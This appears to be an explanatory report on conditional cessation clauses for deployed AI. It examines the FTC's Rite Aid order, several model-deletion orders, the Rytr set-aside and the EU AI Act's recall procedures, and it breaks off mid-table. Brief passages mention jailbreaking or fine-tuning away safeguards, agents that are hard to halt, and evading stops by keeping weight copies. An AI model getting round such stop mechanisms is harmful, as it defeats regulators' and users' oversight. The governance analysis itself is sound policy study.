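# Conditional Cessation Clauses for Deployed AI Systems

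## What a conditional cessation clause is and how it is built

A conditional cessation clause (cessation clause for short) is a rule, order or promise under which an AI system must stop unless someone shows that its risks are under control. Regulators put these clauses in orders against particular companies, legislators put them in statutes, and AI companies put them in their own safety policies. In December 2023, for example, the FTC (Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency) reached a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid that required the chain to discontinue automated biometric surveillance if it could not control the risks to customers. In 2025 the OMB (Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House) told federal agencies that where proper risk mitigation is impossible for AI with potentially significant impacts, "agencies must cease the use of the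 AI".

A cessation clause lets a company keep using a system provided the risks are under control. A fine penalises past conduct but leaves the system running, while a ban applies however safe the system becomes. Rite Aid paid no fine, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), but its settlement also included a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, whatever the technology's accuracy.

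A licence applies earlier than a cessation clause, since nobody may release the system until an authority has approved it. But a licence can also contain a cessation clause, if it lets the authority withdraw approval under certain conditions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), for example, proposes certificates that are suspended or revoked after a material incident, when the supporting evidence proves inaccurate, or when the system changes beyond its approved scope.

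A "kill switch" is different because it is a technical means of stopping a system, with no rule about when to use it. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) examined forty statutes, standards and company frameworks on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Those requirements include duties to build in a stop button and powers to order a halt, so at most seven of the forty contain a clause that depends on whether control has been shown.

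### The parts of a clause

Every clause involves two roles, the provider and the deployer. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer uses the system in its own professional activities. If a shop buys face-matching cameras, the shop is the deployer and the firm that makes the software is the provider.

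The table breaks a cessation clause into nine parts and gives an example of each from a fictional shop whose cameras compare visitors' faces with a list of suspected thieves.

| Part | What it settles | The shop's clause |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Which systems, uses and companies fall under the clause | Any camera system that matches visitors' faces |
| Trigger | The finding or event that makes the duty to stop apply | A finding against the system at the yearly review |
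| Test of control | What has to be true of the risks | No more than 1 visitor in 1,000 wrongly flagged |
| Judge | Who decides whether the system passes | A city inspector |
| Burden of proof | Who must produce the evidence | The inspector in one version, the shop in another |
| Deadline | How long the company has to stop | Ten days from the finding |
| Scope of the stop | What has to cease, and where | Face matching in all branches |
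| Restart condition | What must happen before the system may run again | A check of 3,000 visitors with no wrongful alert |
| Sanction | What follows if the company does not stop | A fine for each day of further use |

Real clauses seldom fill in every row, and the trigger is often the vaguest part. Among the national laws that Perez compares, the trigger in Vietnam's is a "serious incident", in a Korean statute it is imminent harm to life or body, and in Chinese rules for human-like chatbots it is a "major security threat". Companies' triggers tend to be looser. Many large developers have an if-then policy, a published promise that if a model reaches a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards (technical or organisational measures to keep risk down) in place or will pause work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one such policy 25% on its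 criterion for pausing development, because the company promised to "pause development when necessary" without saying when that would be.

The judge may be a public body. Under the EU AI Act, it is usually a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act against AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as large language models. But very often the company judges itself, which Perez calls the self-judging trigger. In the forty instruments, Perez finds only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated company's own view, Korea's and a transitional power in Vietnam's law.

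The argument for putting the burden of proof on the provider is fairly settled. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that several proposals share the same reasoning, that providers know more about their models than regulators do and so should bear the risk of failing to demonstrate compliance. *Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that, in practice, the absence of clear evidence of danger should not be enough, and that regulators could demand positive evidence that developers understand their systems and have adequate safeguards. But providers also have the strongest motive to present what they know favourably, so someone else must be able to check their evidence.

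Deadlines vary widely. A California statute gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence after discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that finds a system in breach sets a deadline of at most 15 working days for correcting, withdrawing or recalling it.

Drafters neglect the restart condition more often than any other part. According to Perez, none of the forty instruments fully specifies when operation may resume. OMB does link stopping to restarting, telling agencies to have a plan for discontinuing an underperforming system until they bring it back into compliance. Without a restart condition, a stop tends to become either a ban or a pause that the company ends when it likes.

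The sanctions for violating a clause depend on its legal form. Many American clauses are part of a consent order, a binding order that a company accepts to settle a regulator's charges. In the FTC's administrative process, the company signs an agreement without admitting liability and waives judicial review (FTC, 2025). The agency usually takes public comments for thirty days, then decides whether to make the order final. After that, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation. An if-then policy has no comparable enforcement process unless a statute provides one, and otherwise depends on the company's concern for its reputation.

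### What has to stop

"Stop" can mean at least four things. If the shop ceases use, it turns off its cameras, but the provider keeps selling the same software to others. Withdrawal, as the EU AI Act defines it, prevents further supply but leaves existing customers with a working system. Recall applies to the systems those customers already have, which are returned, taken out of service or disabled. Deletion destroys the system itself. Lawyers use the term algorithmic disgorgement when a regulator orders a company to delete models or algorithms because it built them from unlawfully obtained or used data. Rite Aid, for example, had to delete algorithms developed from its customers' images. A narrower option would be machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from the start.

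How much of this is feasible depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Often the provider keeps them on its own servers and customers only send requests, so the provider can stop service in stages. *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out the steps: slow down access, suspend a single customer, retire one version of the model with notice, or shut down the whole platform. It finds that four vendors offer parts of this sequence.

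Other providers let users download the weights. Nobody can recall the model after that, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, and users can get past its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further) or by jailbreaking (wording requests to defeat them). A withdrawal order can still close the official download page, but it does not affect copies already downloaded.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and code, are also difficult to stop, even when the weights have not been moved. Perez lists six places where an agent could be halted: the model, its connections to tools and services, the server on which the agent's program runs, the servers on which the model runs, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. Halting one may leave the others working, so a provider can shut down the model while instructions it has already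 issued are still being carried out. Halting the agent at any of these places does not undo a sent message or a completed payment. A clause that requires only that "the system must stop" does not specify which of the six the company has to shut down.

### When the evidence is missing

Every cessation clause contains a default rule that determines whether the system runs or stops when nobody can tell if the risks are under control, even if the drafters never considered the question. Read strictly, the definition of a cessation clause requires the system to stop. Many actual clauses are weaker than the definition, sometimes because of a single word.

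The shop's clause could be written in two ways with the same threshold. In the first version, the shop must switch the cameras off *if* the evidence shows that they wrongly flag more than 1 visitor in 1,000. In the second, it must switch them off *unless* the evidence shows that they wrongly flag no more than 1 in 1,000. Suppose the shop learns at the yearly review that the guards never recorded which alerts were mistaken, so nobody knows the error rate. The first version lets the cameras stay on, while the second requires the shop to switch them off.

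Thin evidence produces the same split. If the inspector checks 1,000 visitors and finds one wrongful alert, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate stretches from far below 1 in 1,000 to more than 5 in 1,000. The data therefore can't show whether the true rate is above or below 1 in 1,000, so the cameras again run under the first version and stop under the second. To satisfy the second version with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 3,000 checked visitors without a wrongful alert, because a system that errs once in 1,000 visitors has only about a 5% chance of producing that result (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The default also changes the shop's incentive to keep records, since it gains by keeping none under the first version, while every month without them brings it closer to a stop under the second.

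The default usually follows the burden of proof, because whoever carries the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. But a regulator may require the company to prove its case and still let the system run by default until a deadline while the company gathers the proof.

Existing rules differ on whether a system keeps running by default. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, an authority that suspects a risk must evaluate the system and find a breach before it can order corrective action, so the system runs in the meantime. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models takes the opposite approach. As METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces it, companies that sign the code will proceed only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". But as Perez observes, the signatory makes that determination itself, which deprives the strict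 default of much of its force. A more radical version would use processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Perez points out that this reverses the default, and that its value depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence.

Stopping by default can also do harm, because it shuts down systems that are safe but untested, including some that people may rely on. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The better default depends on whether it is worse to stop a safe system or to leave an unsafe one running, so it may differ between a shop's cameras and a hospital's monitoring software.

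### Three meanings of "controlled"

Phrases such as "cannot control" or "proper risk mitigation" do not by themselves specify what a company has to show, and at least three readings of them are in use.

The strictest condition is that the harm is gone. Article 82 of the EU AI Act, in the passage Perez quotes, lets an authority demand measures ensuring that a system "no longer presents that risk". The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so a literal reading would require one of the two to fall to zero, which hardly any working system could achieve. Authorities may well accept some remaining risk, but the wording doesn't specify how much.

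More commonly, "controlled" means that the harm has fallen to an acceptable level. If-then policies mostly use this definition, and the difficulty is deciding what level is acceptable and who sets it. In the policy that METR excerpts, the developer xAI said its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries on an internal test. Setting a number makes it possible to check whether the model meets the threshold, but whether 1 in 20 is low enough is a separate judgement, which xAI made itself.

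The remaining reading concerns evidence about performance. The law firm Baker Botts' *FTC settles with Rite Aid over facial recognition* summarises the order as requiring Rite Aid to discontinue any system without "competent and reliable scientific evidence of accuracy". Under such a test, a gap in the evidence is enough to trigger cessation, so the default is to stop. However, a camera system may identify faces almost perfectly and still be used to harass people, which is presumably why the order also covers systems that create a risk of harm or discrimination.

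The shop's cameras can pass one reading and fail another. If they wrongly flag 1 visitor in 2,000, they fail the first reading, because some visitors are still falsely accused, but pass the second, which sets a limit of 1 in 1,000. They pass the third only if someone ran a sound test and kept the results.

Even careful drafting of the nine parts leaves three questions open. The first is who judges whether the risks are controlled, since the company that runs the system usually knows most about it and loses most from a stop. The second is how an outsider can verify that a system has stopped. Perez finds that even the EU AI Act's chain of notification duties doesn't require anyone to confirm this. The third is how companies and users evade a stop, for example by keeping a copy of the weights, relabelling the system or moving it beyond the regulator's reach.

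## Orders of the US Federal Trade Commission to stop systems and delete models

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of March 5, 2024 requires Rite Aid to stop using any surveillance system whose risks it cannot control. This requirement takes up about half a page of the 29-page order. The rest bans the company from using facial recognition for five years, makes it delete what it had built, and lists what it must measure and record before it runs any other biometric system. Those provisions largely determine who judges whether the risks are under control, and how anyone else could check.

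### What the FTC alleged

From at least 2012 until 2020, Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores, mostly in large urban areas. According to the FTC's account of its complaint, employees uploaded pictures of people the company accused of committing or attempting crimes in its stores. Many were poor-quality screenshots or phone photos, and the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. When the software matched a visitor to someone on the list, employees received an alert on a company phone. For most entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

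Many matches were plainly wrong. In one five-day period, a single image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another image in May 2020, and in the following months it produced over 1,000 alerts, nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period. Of the alerts for that image, 99% were in the Los Angeles area. Employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families and sent them away without their medicines. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in plurality-Black and plurality-Asian communities than in plurality-White ones.

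Rite Aid had no way of knowing how often the system erred. Its first vendor expressly disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, and Rite Aid asked neither of its two vendors for test results and kept no accurate record of the outcomes of the alerts. Like the fictional shop whose guards wrote nothing down, it could have kept running the system under a clause that required a stop only if the evidence showed a high error rate.

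The complaint's other count concerned a 2010 FTC order that required Rite Aid to maintain an information security programme. The FTC alleged that the company had assessed many of its service providers orally and lacked backup documents even for some that it rated "high risk". Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The new order depends heavily on the company's own records, even though the FTC had just accused Rite Aid of keeping poor records under the old one.

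### The ban, the deletion and the monitoring programme

Provision I bars Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in any shop, pharmacy or online store, or helping anyone else to do so. It allows the technology for identifying employees and for medical services, with the person's consent. According to the trade magazine Chain Store Age, Rite Aid had not used facial recognition in its stores since 2020. The ban therefore prevented the company from resuming a practice it had stopped more than three years earlier.

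Provision II gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete the photos and videos from the old system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them "in whole or in part", and to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Within 60 days it had to identify the third parties that had received any of this material, send them the complaint and the order, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation. It then had ten days to forward each reply to the FTC. Government bodies are exempt, so a police department could keep any photo it had received. The order sets out no next step if a recipient never answers.

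Provision III applies to every automated biometric system that Rite Aid might use on customers for security or surveillance, including systems that analyse voices or the way people walk. It would also apply to facial recognition once the ban ended. Before switching such a system on, the company must set up a monitoring programme, put it in writing (III.A) and name a qualified employee to run it (III.B).

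The programme starts with a written assessment of the risks to customers, which the company must repeat at least once a year (III.C). The assessment must cover what happens to people whom the system misidentifies, how well the training data represent the people the system will scan, which neighbourhoods the stores serve, and whether customers can avoid the system and still shop there. The company must adopt safeguards proportionate to the severity and likelihood of each risk (III.D). It must test the system before deployment and every twelve months, on consenting volunteers and under conditions close to real use. The tests must establish the error rate and whether it varies significantly by race, sex, age or disability.

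Staff must also record whether each alert was wrong and what they did in response. At least once a month, the company must review its watchlist and remove any image that has produced two or more inaccurate results. Under that rule, the company would have had to remove the image behind the 900 alerts within weeks. Once a year, the company must evaluate the whole programme and correct the risks it finds (III.E), and the board receives the results (III.F).

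Provision IV adds evidence from customers by requiring Rite Aid to notify people it puts on a watchlist or acts against, unless safety concerns prevent this, and to investigate each complaint. When the company has to decide whether to stop, it should therefore have test results, a log of alerts and a file of complaints. It had hardly any of these in the years the FTC's complaint describes.

### The two conditions for stopping

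Clause III.G bars Rite Aid from deploying a system, and requires it to discontinue one already running, if either of two conditions is met, one concerning evidence and the other concerning harm.

The evidence condition is met when Rite Aid lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system's outputs are likely to be accurate. The order defines such evidence as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, and that their profession generally accepts as yielding reliable results. The amount of evidence must meet the standards of the field, and the company must consider it alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence. One favourable study from a vendor is therefore not enough if better studies contradict it.

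The harm condition has two parts, both of which must be met. The first is that Rite Aid has reason to believe that its use of the system contributes to a risk that inaccurate outputs will cause customers substantial injury, discrimination, stigma or severe emotional distress. The second is that changes to the programme have failed to ensure that the risks are "substantially and timely eliminated". A gap in the evidence is enough to stop a system under the evidence condition, but under the harm condition the system keeps running until there is reason to believe in the danger. However, "reason to believe" demands more of the company than a standard of actual belief would, because a manager who ignores a large number of complaints still has reason to believe them.

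The order's wording is fairly loose. "Substantially" softens the very strict standard that "eliminated" would set, and the order gives no number for either word. It also sets no number of days for "timely", although the programme's evaluations may be a year apart. The harm must come from *inaccurate* outputs, so the clause does not cover a system that identifies people correctly and whose operators then harass them. Summaries that mention a risk of harm in general therefore make the clause sound broader than it is.

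Rite Aid itself first decides whether either condition holds. Each depends on what the company possesses or has reason to believe, and nobody has to approve its conclusion before it deploys a system. The "qualified persons" who produce the evidence may be its own employees or the vendor's. The FTC can disagree later, but it would first have to learn that the company's conclusion was questionable. The clause has no separate restart condition. Since it prohibits deploying a system as well as continuing to use one, the company could switch a system back on once neither condition held, again on its own judgement.

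### Would an accurate system pass?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what "accurate" means. Suppose a chain's cameras make 1,000,000 scans, of which 100 are of people on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of them, which gives 90 correct alerts. It wrongly matches only 0.1% of the other 999,900 visitors, but that still makes about 1,000 false alerts. The probability that an alert is correct is therefore

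90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%.

About eleven out of twelve alerts point to the wrong person because only 1 in 10,000 people scanned is on the watchlist. When the base rate is this low, even a rare error produces many false alerts.

| Situation | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 listed people in 1,000,000 scans, 0.1% false matches | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
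| The same stores with 0.01% false matches | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| A test on 1,000 volunteers, 500 of them listed, 0.1% false matches | 450 | 0.5 on average | 99.9% |

Whether the system meets the evidence condition depends on what counts as an "output". The order defines outputs to include matches, alerts and any "determination" or "inference", and it treats missed matches as well as false ones as inaccurate outputs. A company could argue that every scan produces an output, even when it finds no match. By that measure, the system is right 99.9% of the time, with about 1,010 errors in a million scans. If only alerts count, it is right 8% of the time and fails the condition.

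Counting alerts is the better reading. A camera that never raised an alert would be right in 99.99% of scans, so it would pass under the other reading despite being useless. In its complaint, the FTC also faulted Rite Aid for having no reasonable basis to believe that "any given match alert was likely to be accurate". If "likely" means more likely than not, the false match rate in this example would have to fall below about 1 in 11,000.

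The last row of the table shows why the test conditions matter. The software is the same, but half the volunteers are on the list, so nearly every alert is correct. The order requires tests that materially replicate actual use, which should rule out relying on the 99.9% alone. But a test with consenting volunteers can hardly reproduce a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the company would have to measure the false match rate on volunteers and then use it to estimate how often alerts would be correct for real customers.

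A longer watchlist produces more false matches, even if the software stays the same. If the chance of a false match is 1 in 10 million for each comparison of two faces, a list of 10,000 faces gives a false match in about 0.1% of scans, and a list of 50,000 gives one in about 0.5%. Telling staff to enrol as many people as possible therefore increases false alerts.

The harm condition depends on what employees do with the alerts. If they confront everyone whom the software flags, about 1,000 visits end in a false accusation, and the company would very likely have reason to believe in substantial harm. If a trained guard first compares the pictures, rejecting 95% of the false alerts and keeping 95% of the correct ones, about 50 false alerts and 86 correct ones remain, so most interventions would concern the right person. Rite Aid would have to decide whether a fall from 1,000 false accusations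 to 50 "substantially" eliminates the risk, because the order does not specify a figure.

### Reports, records and outside checks

From Provision VI onwards, the order deals mostly with disclosure and supervision. Notices in stores and online must state which biometric data a system collects, what outputs it generates, what those outputs are for and when the company will delete the data. Customers can learn from a notice that a system exists, but a missing notice doesn't prove that there isn't one.

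Rite Aid's chief executive or another senior manager must certify to the FTC every year that the company has implemented the order and has corrected or disclosed every material breach it knows of. The company must also submit a sworn compliance report after the first year. It must create records of its compliance for twenty years and keep each one for five years. These records include the material behind every risk assessment and anything that tends to show a violation. The company must produce documents or further sworn reports within fourteen days of a written request. FTC staff may also interview willing employees and pose as customers.

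The order requires an independent assessor only for data security. Every two years, a professional approved by an FTC official must examine the company's information security programme, including passwords and vendor contracts, without relying primarily on management's assurances (Provisions VIII and IX). No outsider has to examine the evidence that a surveillance system is accurate or the decision to keep it running, so Rite Aid can decide for itself whether its surveillance leads to false accusations. The breach of the 2010 order explains why the FTC paid attention to data security, but not why it left independent assessment out of Provision III, where the company has at least as much reason to judge itself leniently.

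The order lasts twenty years, until March 2044, or longer if the government sues over a violation. Rite Aid's stores lasted nineteen months.

### What became of the clause

Rite Aid had filed for bankruptcy in October 2023, two months before the settlement, so the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval. Radio Big Boy's *National Pharmacy Chain Closes All Stores After Bankruptcy Battles* (2025) reports that the company emerged from bankruptcy in 2024 with $2.5 billion of debt. It filed again in May 2025. Bacon's *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (2025) reports that the last 89 stores closed in the week of the company's final announcement. The Washington Examiner's *Rite Aid closes all of its stores nationwide* (2025) dates that announcement to Friday, October 3.

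The five-year ban would have run until March 2029, so clause III.G never applied to facial recognition in a Rite Aid store. In those nineteen months, it could have applied only to other biometric systems. The best-known American cessation clause therefore provides no evidence of whether a company would stop a working facial recognition system based on its own findings.

The order still binds Rite Aid's "successors and assigns", and the FTC's page on the federal court case lists it as "Pending". But other companies have taken over much of the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the pharmacy chain CVS now runs 63 former stores of Rite Aid and its subsidiary Bartell Drugs, and has taken over the prescription files of 626 pharmacies in 15 states. The order does not define "successor", and buying some of a bankrupt company's assets does not necessarily make the buyer one. If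 CVS is not a successor, it could install facial recognition in a former Rite Aid store without any duty under III.G. Rite Aid's two software vendors are not named as parties, so the order does not require them to stop supplying other shops.

### Orders to delete models

Provision II required deletion by a fixed deadline, regardless of any later finding about risk. The FTC had by then been ordering companies to delete models for more than four years. The table compares five other cases of algorithmic disgorgement.

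| Case | Alleged wrong | Products to delete | What could save the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceptive collection of Facebook users' data | Any work product from the data, including "algorithms or equations" | Only a legal duty to preserve them |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Facial recognition without the promised opt-in, and photos kept after users left | Models and algorithms developed with users' biometric data | Users' consent, for face embeddings |
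| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | Collection of children's data without proper parental consent | Models and algorithms developed with the children's data | Parental consent |
| Ring, 2023 | Staff access to customers' private videos | Models and algorithms derived from the videos | No exception in the FTC's announcement |
| X-Mode, 2024 | Sale of sensitive location data without adequate safeguards | Models, algorithms and derived data such as audience segments | Consent, or making the data anonymous or non-sensitive |

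Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had used data from a Facebook app. The FTC's *Final Order* gave the company ten days from the order's effective date to delete the data and everything that originated from them, and thirty days to confirm the deletion under oath. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute. The app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and the company's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, settled with the FTC and also had to delete related work product.

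Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and sold facial recognition under the name Paravision. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum thirty days to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had ninety days to delete face embeddings, the strings of numbers that software computes from faces to compare them, unless the users consented to their being kept. It also had ninety days to delete every model or algorithm developed even partly with users' biometric data, regardless of consent. The lawyers Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) thought this settlement was the first to require deletion of intellectual property developed from unlawfully obtained data. The Cambridge Analytica order had already covered algorithms, but that company no longer had a working business. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, but according to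 the law firm Weil (2021), Paravision was still operating after the FTC announced the settlement.

The FTC gave WW, formerly Weight Watchers, thirty days to obtain parents' consent if it wanted to keep the data of children who used its weight-loss app Kurbo. Even with that consent, WW had to destroy any models that had used illegally collected data. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, describes the case as the first under the children's privacy law COPPA to require the deletion of models as well as data. The FTC ordered Ring, Amazon's maker of home security cameras, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos that the company had unlawfully reviewed. The law firm Hunton reports that Ring also had to pay $5.8 million.

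The order against X-Mode, a seller of location data now called Outlogic, is the only one that may contain an exception for models. It defines the products to be deleted as any model, algorithm or derived data developed "in whole or part" from the old location data. In its announcement, the FTC wrote that X-Mode must delete the data and the products unless it obtains consent or makes the data anonymous or non-sensitive, which suggests that the exception covers both. The legal blog Inside Privacy applies the exception only to the data and lists the deletion of models as a separate duty. That reading would match the earlier orders, under which consent could allow a company to keep data but never a model.

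That pattern makes some sense, because a company can sort photos by consent but can't easily divide a finished model in the same way. It also means that algorithmic disgorgement is rarely a cessation clause in the strict sense. The trigger is a past wrong, and the company can't avert deletion by showing that the model is accurate or harmless.

The FTC generally relies on a company's word that it has deleted the material. Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all had to provide a written statement under penalty of perjury. If Everalbum kept anything because of a legal duty, such as preserving evidence for a lawsuit, it had to describe the material and the duty in detail, and later swear that it had deleted the material. None of the four had to let an inspector routinely search its servers for copies. Signers can be prosecuted for lying under oath, but they can't disclose copies they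 don't know about. Experiments are needed to determine whether any technical method could find such copies.

### The legal basis and the price of a breach

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC can issue an order itself, as it did against Everalbum. It can also ask a federal court for a permanent injunction under Section 13(b), as it did in its complaint against Ring. The Department of Justice took the WW case to court, which also involved the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA).

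Neither section of the FTC Act mentions deleting models, and none of the five companies challenged the FTC's authority to order it. Four settled, and Cambridge Analytica lost because nobody opposed the FTC's motion. A company that valued its model more than a quick settlement could still ask a court to decide whether the FTC has this authority and how far it extends.

Financial penalties for violating a final order vary widely. Facebook paid $5 billion for violating a 2012 FTC order, according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Rite Aid, already bankrupt when it settled, paid no fine over the 2010 order and received a longer order instead. The threat of a large penalty may do little to deter a company close to insolvency, and its effect on other companies also depends on how likely they are to be caught.

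### The debate over deleting models

The main argument for the remedy is that a wrongdoer should not keep the gains. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum deletion an "important course correction", because the FTC had allowed Google and Facebook to keep algorithms they had improved with unlawfully obtained data. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, likewise argues that if Everalbum could go on using the model, it would keep the benefit of photos that people had never agreed to share for that purpose. Deleting only the photos would hardly hurt the company, since it had already trained the model on them.

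Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, add that the remedy gives consent some force, though mostly after the fact. People rarely have a say in how a company builds a model from their data, but their lack of consent can lead the FTC to order the model deleted. Whitney and Norman also note that a developer can get around this by training on synthetic data, such as artificial faces, which makes it harder to trace a model back to the people whose pictures went into the face generator. The words "in whole or in part" might still cover such a model, but the FTC would first have to trace it back to those pictures.

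The strongest objection to the Everalbum wording is about proportion. Suppose two companies each train a model on ten million photos. One obtained all its photos unlawfully, and the other obtained only 1,000 of them unlawfully, or 0.01%. Read literally, the wording applies equally to both models, although removing the 1,000 photos before training would probably have made no noticeable difference to the second. A payment equal to the unlawful gain would suit the second case better, but hardly anyone can calculate how much a given set of photos contributed to a model, and the company holds most of the information needed to try. If deletion required a minimum share of unlawful data, a company could stay below it by adding enough lawful data. A court could deal with the extreme cases without fixing a share in advance, by considering how much unlawful data the company used and whether it knew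 the data was unlawful.

Deletion can also hurt customers who did nothing wrong but have built their own products on the model or depend on it at work. This mattered little for Cambridge Analytica, which had collapsed, but it would matter a great deal for a general-purpose AI model with millions of users. A deadline like Everalbum's ninety days could partly address the problem by leaving time to warn customers and train a replacement on lawful data. Ninety days may be enough for a small facial recognition model, but a large language model can take months to replace and cost enormous sums.

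Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that machine unlearning, which might spare both the model and its users, cannot undo the legal wrong. Even if unlearning made the model behave exactly like one retrained without the unlawful data, they argue, the company would still be liable for having copied the material. They add that the weights may still hold value from the protected works, so a remedy may in some cases have to apply to the model itself.

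Their case is mainly about copyright and assumes that unauthorised training infringes it, although they acknowledge that legal scholars have generally viewed training more favourably. They also write that a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft but may receive a lighter punishment. By the same reasoning, successful unlearning might not excuse a company, but it could give a court reason to order payment and leave the model in place.

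Both sides are arguing about how a company obtained its data, which has little bearing on whether its system is safe. After deleting a model, a company can train another on lawfully obtained photos, and the new model can produce just as many false alerts. Provision II of the Rite Aid order would not prevent that, so the order also needed Provision III.G.

### The Rytr order and the review of existing orders

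The FTC can also withdraw restrictions of this kind, as it did in December 2025 for Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. One of Rytr's tools generated customer reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC's 2024 complaint alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool was likely useful only for deception. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The order became final on December 16, 2024, over the dissents of two commissioners, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman.

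In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the Commission voted 2-0 to set aside the entire Rytr order, according to its announcement. Inside Privacy describes this as the first FTC action under the plan.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies on Section 5(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the Commission change or cancel an order when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it. The Commission must normally notify the company first and give it thirty days to answer, but Rytr consented and waived that right. This procedure gives the company a chance to object, but it does little for consumers when the company wants the order set aside.

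On the merits, the Commission found that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of such use. The tool also had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors. The comparison is imperfect because the tool produces fake reviews much faster than a pencil does, but the lack of evidence of actual harm was a real weakness in the complaint.

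The Commission added that it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law or that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. As an example, it cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised an AI service as a "robot lawyer".

These reasons apply much less well to Rite Aid. The complaint against it described employees searching, accusing and expelling customers, and III.G permits a biometric system if the company has dealt with its risks and can show that it is accurate. Because a conditional clause leaves legitimate uses open, it is easier to defend against claims that it burdens innovation than Rytr's outright ban. The deletion orders also rest on alleged violations in collecting or handling data, not on what a customer might do with a tool. But the review covers all the FTC's final orders, and the Commission has broad discretion over what the public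 interest requires. Two commissioners ended Rytr's ban about a year after it became final.

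## EU powers to restrict, withdraw and recall AI systems and models

Each FTC order binds a single company, usually with its consent, whereas the EU AI Act gives public authorities standing powers over any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it is based. National market surveillance authorities can stop AI systems, such as the fictional shop's cameras, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, can restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose AI models. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model and reports researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven because so much of it falls to the member states.

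### How a national authority stops a system

The procedure in Article 79 of the EU AI Act starts when a market surveillance authority has "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act takes its definition of risk from the EU's general rules on product checks, under which a product presents a risk if it could do more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. By this definition, an ordinary kitchen knife does not present a risk merely because it can cut its owner.

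The authority must then evaluate the system against every requirement of the Act that applies to it. The authority can demand the provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, or within any shorter period set by other EU product law. The general product rules give the company at least ten working days to comment before the order, unless the matter is too urgent. The company must then take corrective action for every copy it has supplied anywhere in the EU.

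If the company does not do enough in time, the authority must provisionally ban, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. It notifies the Commission and the other states of the breach, the risk, the duration of the measures and the company's arguments. The Commission and the other states have three months to object, or 30 days if the Act prohibits the practice outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must restrict the system too.

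An objection starts the Union safeguard procedure in Article 81. The Commission consults the company and the state that imposed the measure, evaluates the measure and decides whether it was justified. It must decide within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for a prohibited practice. If it upholds the measure, every state must take similar action. Otherwise, the state that imposed the measure must lift it.

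| Step | Who has to show what | Time limit |
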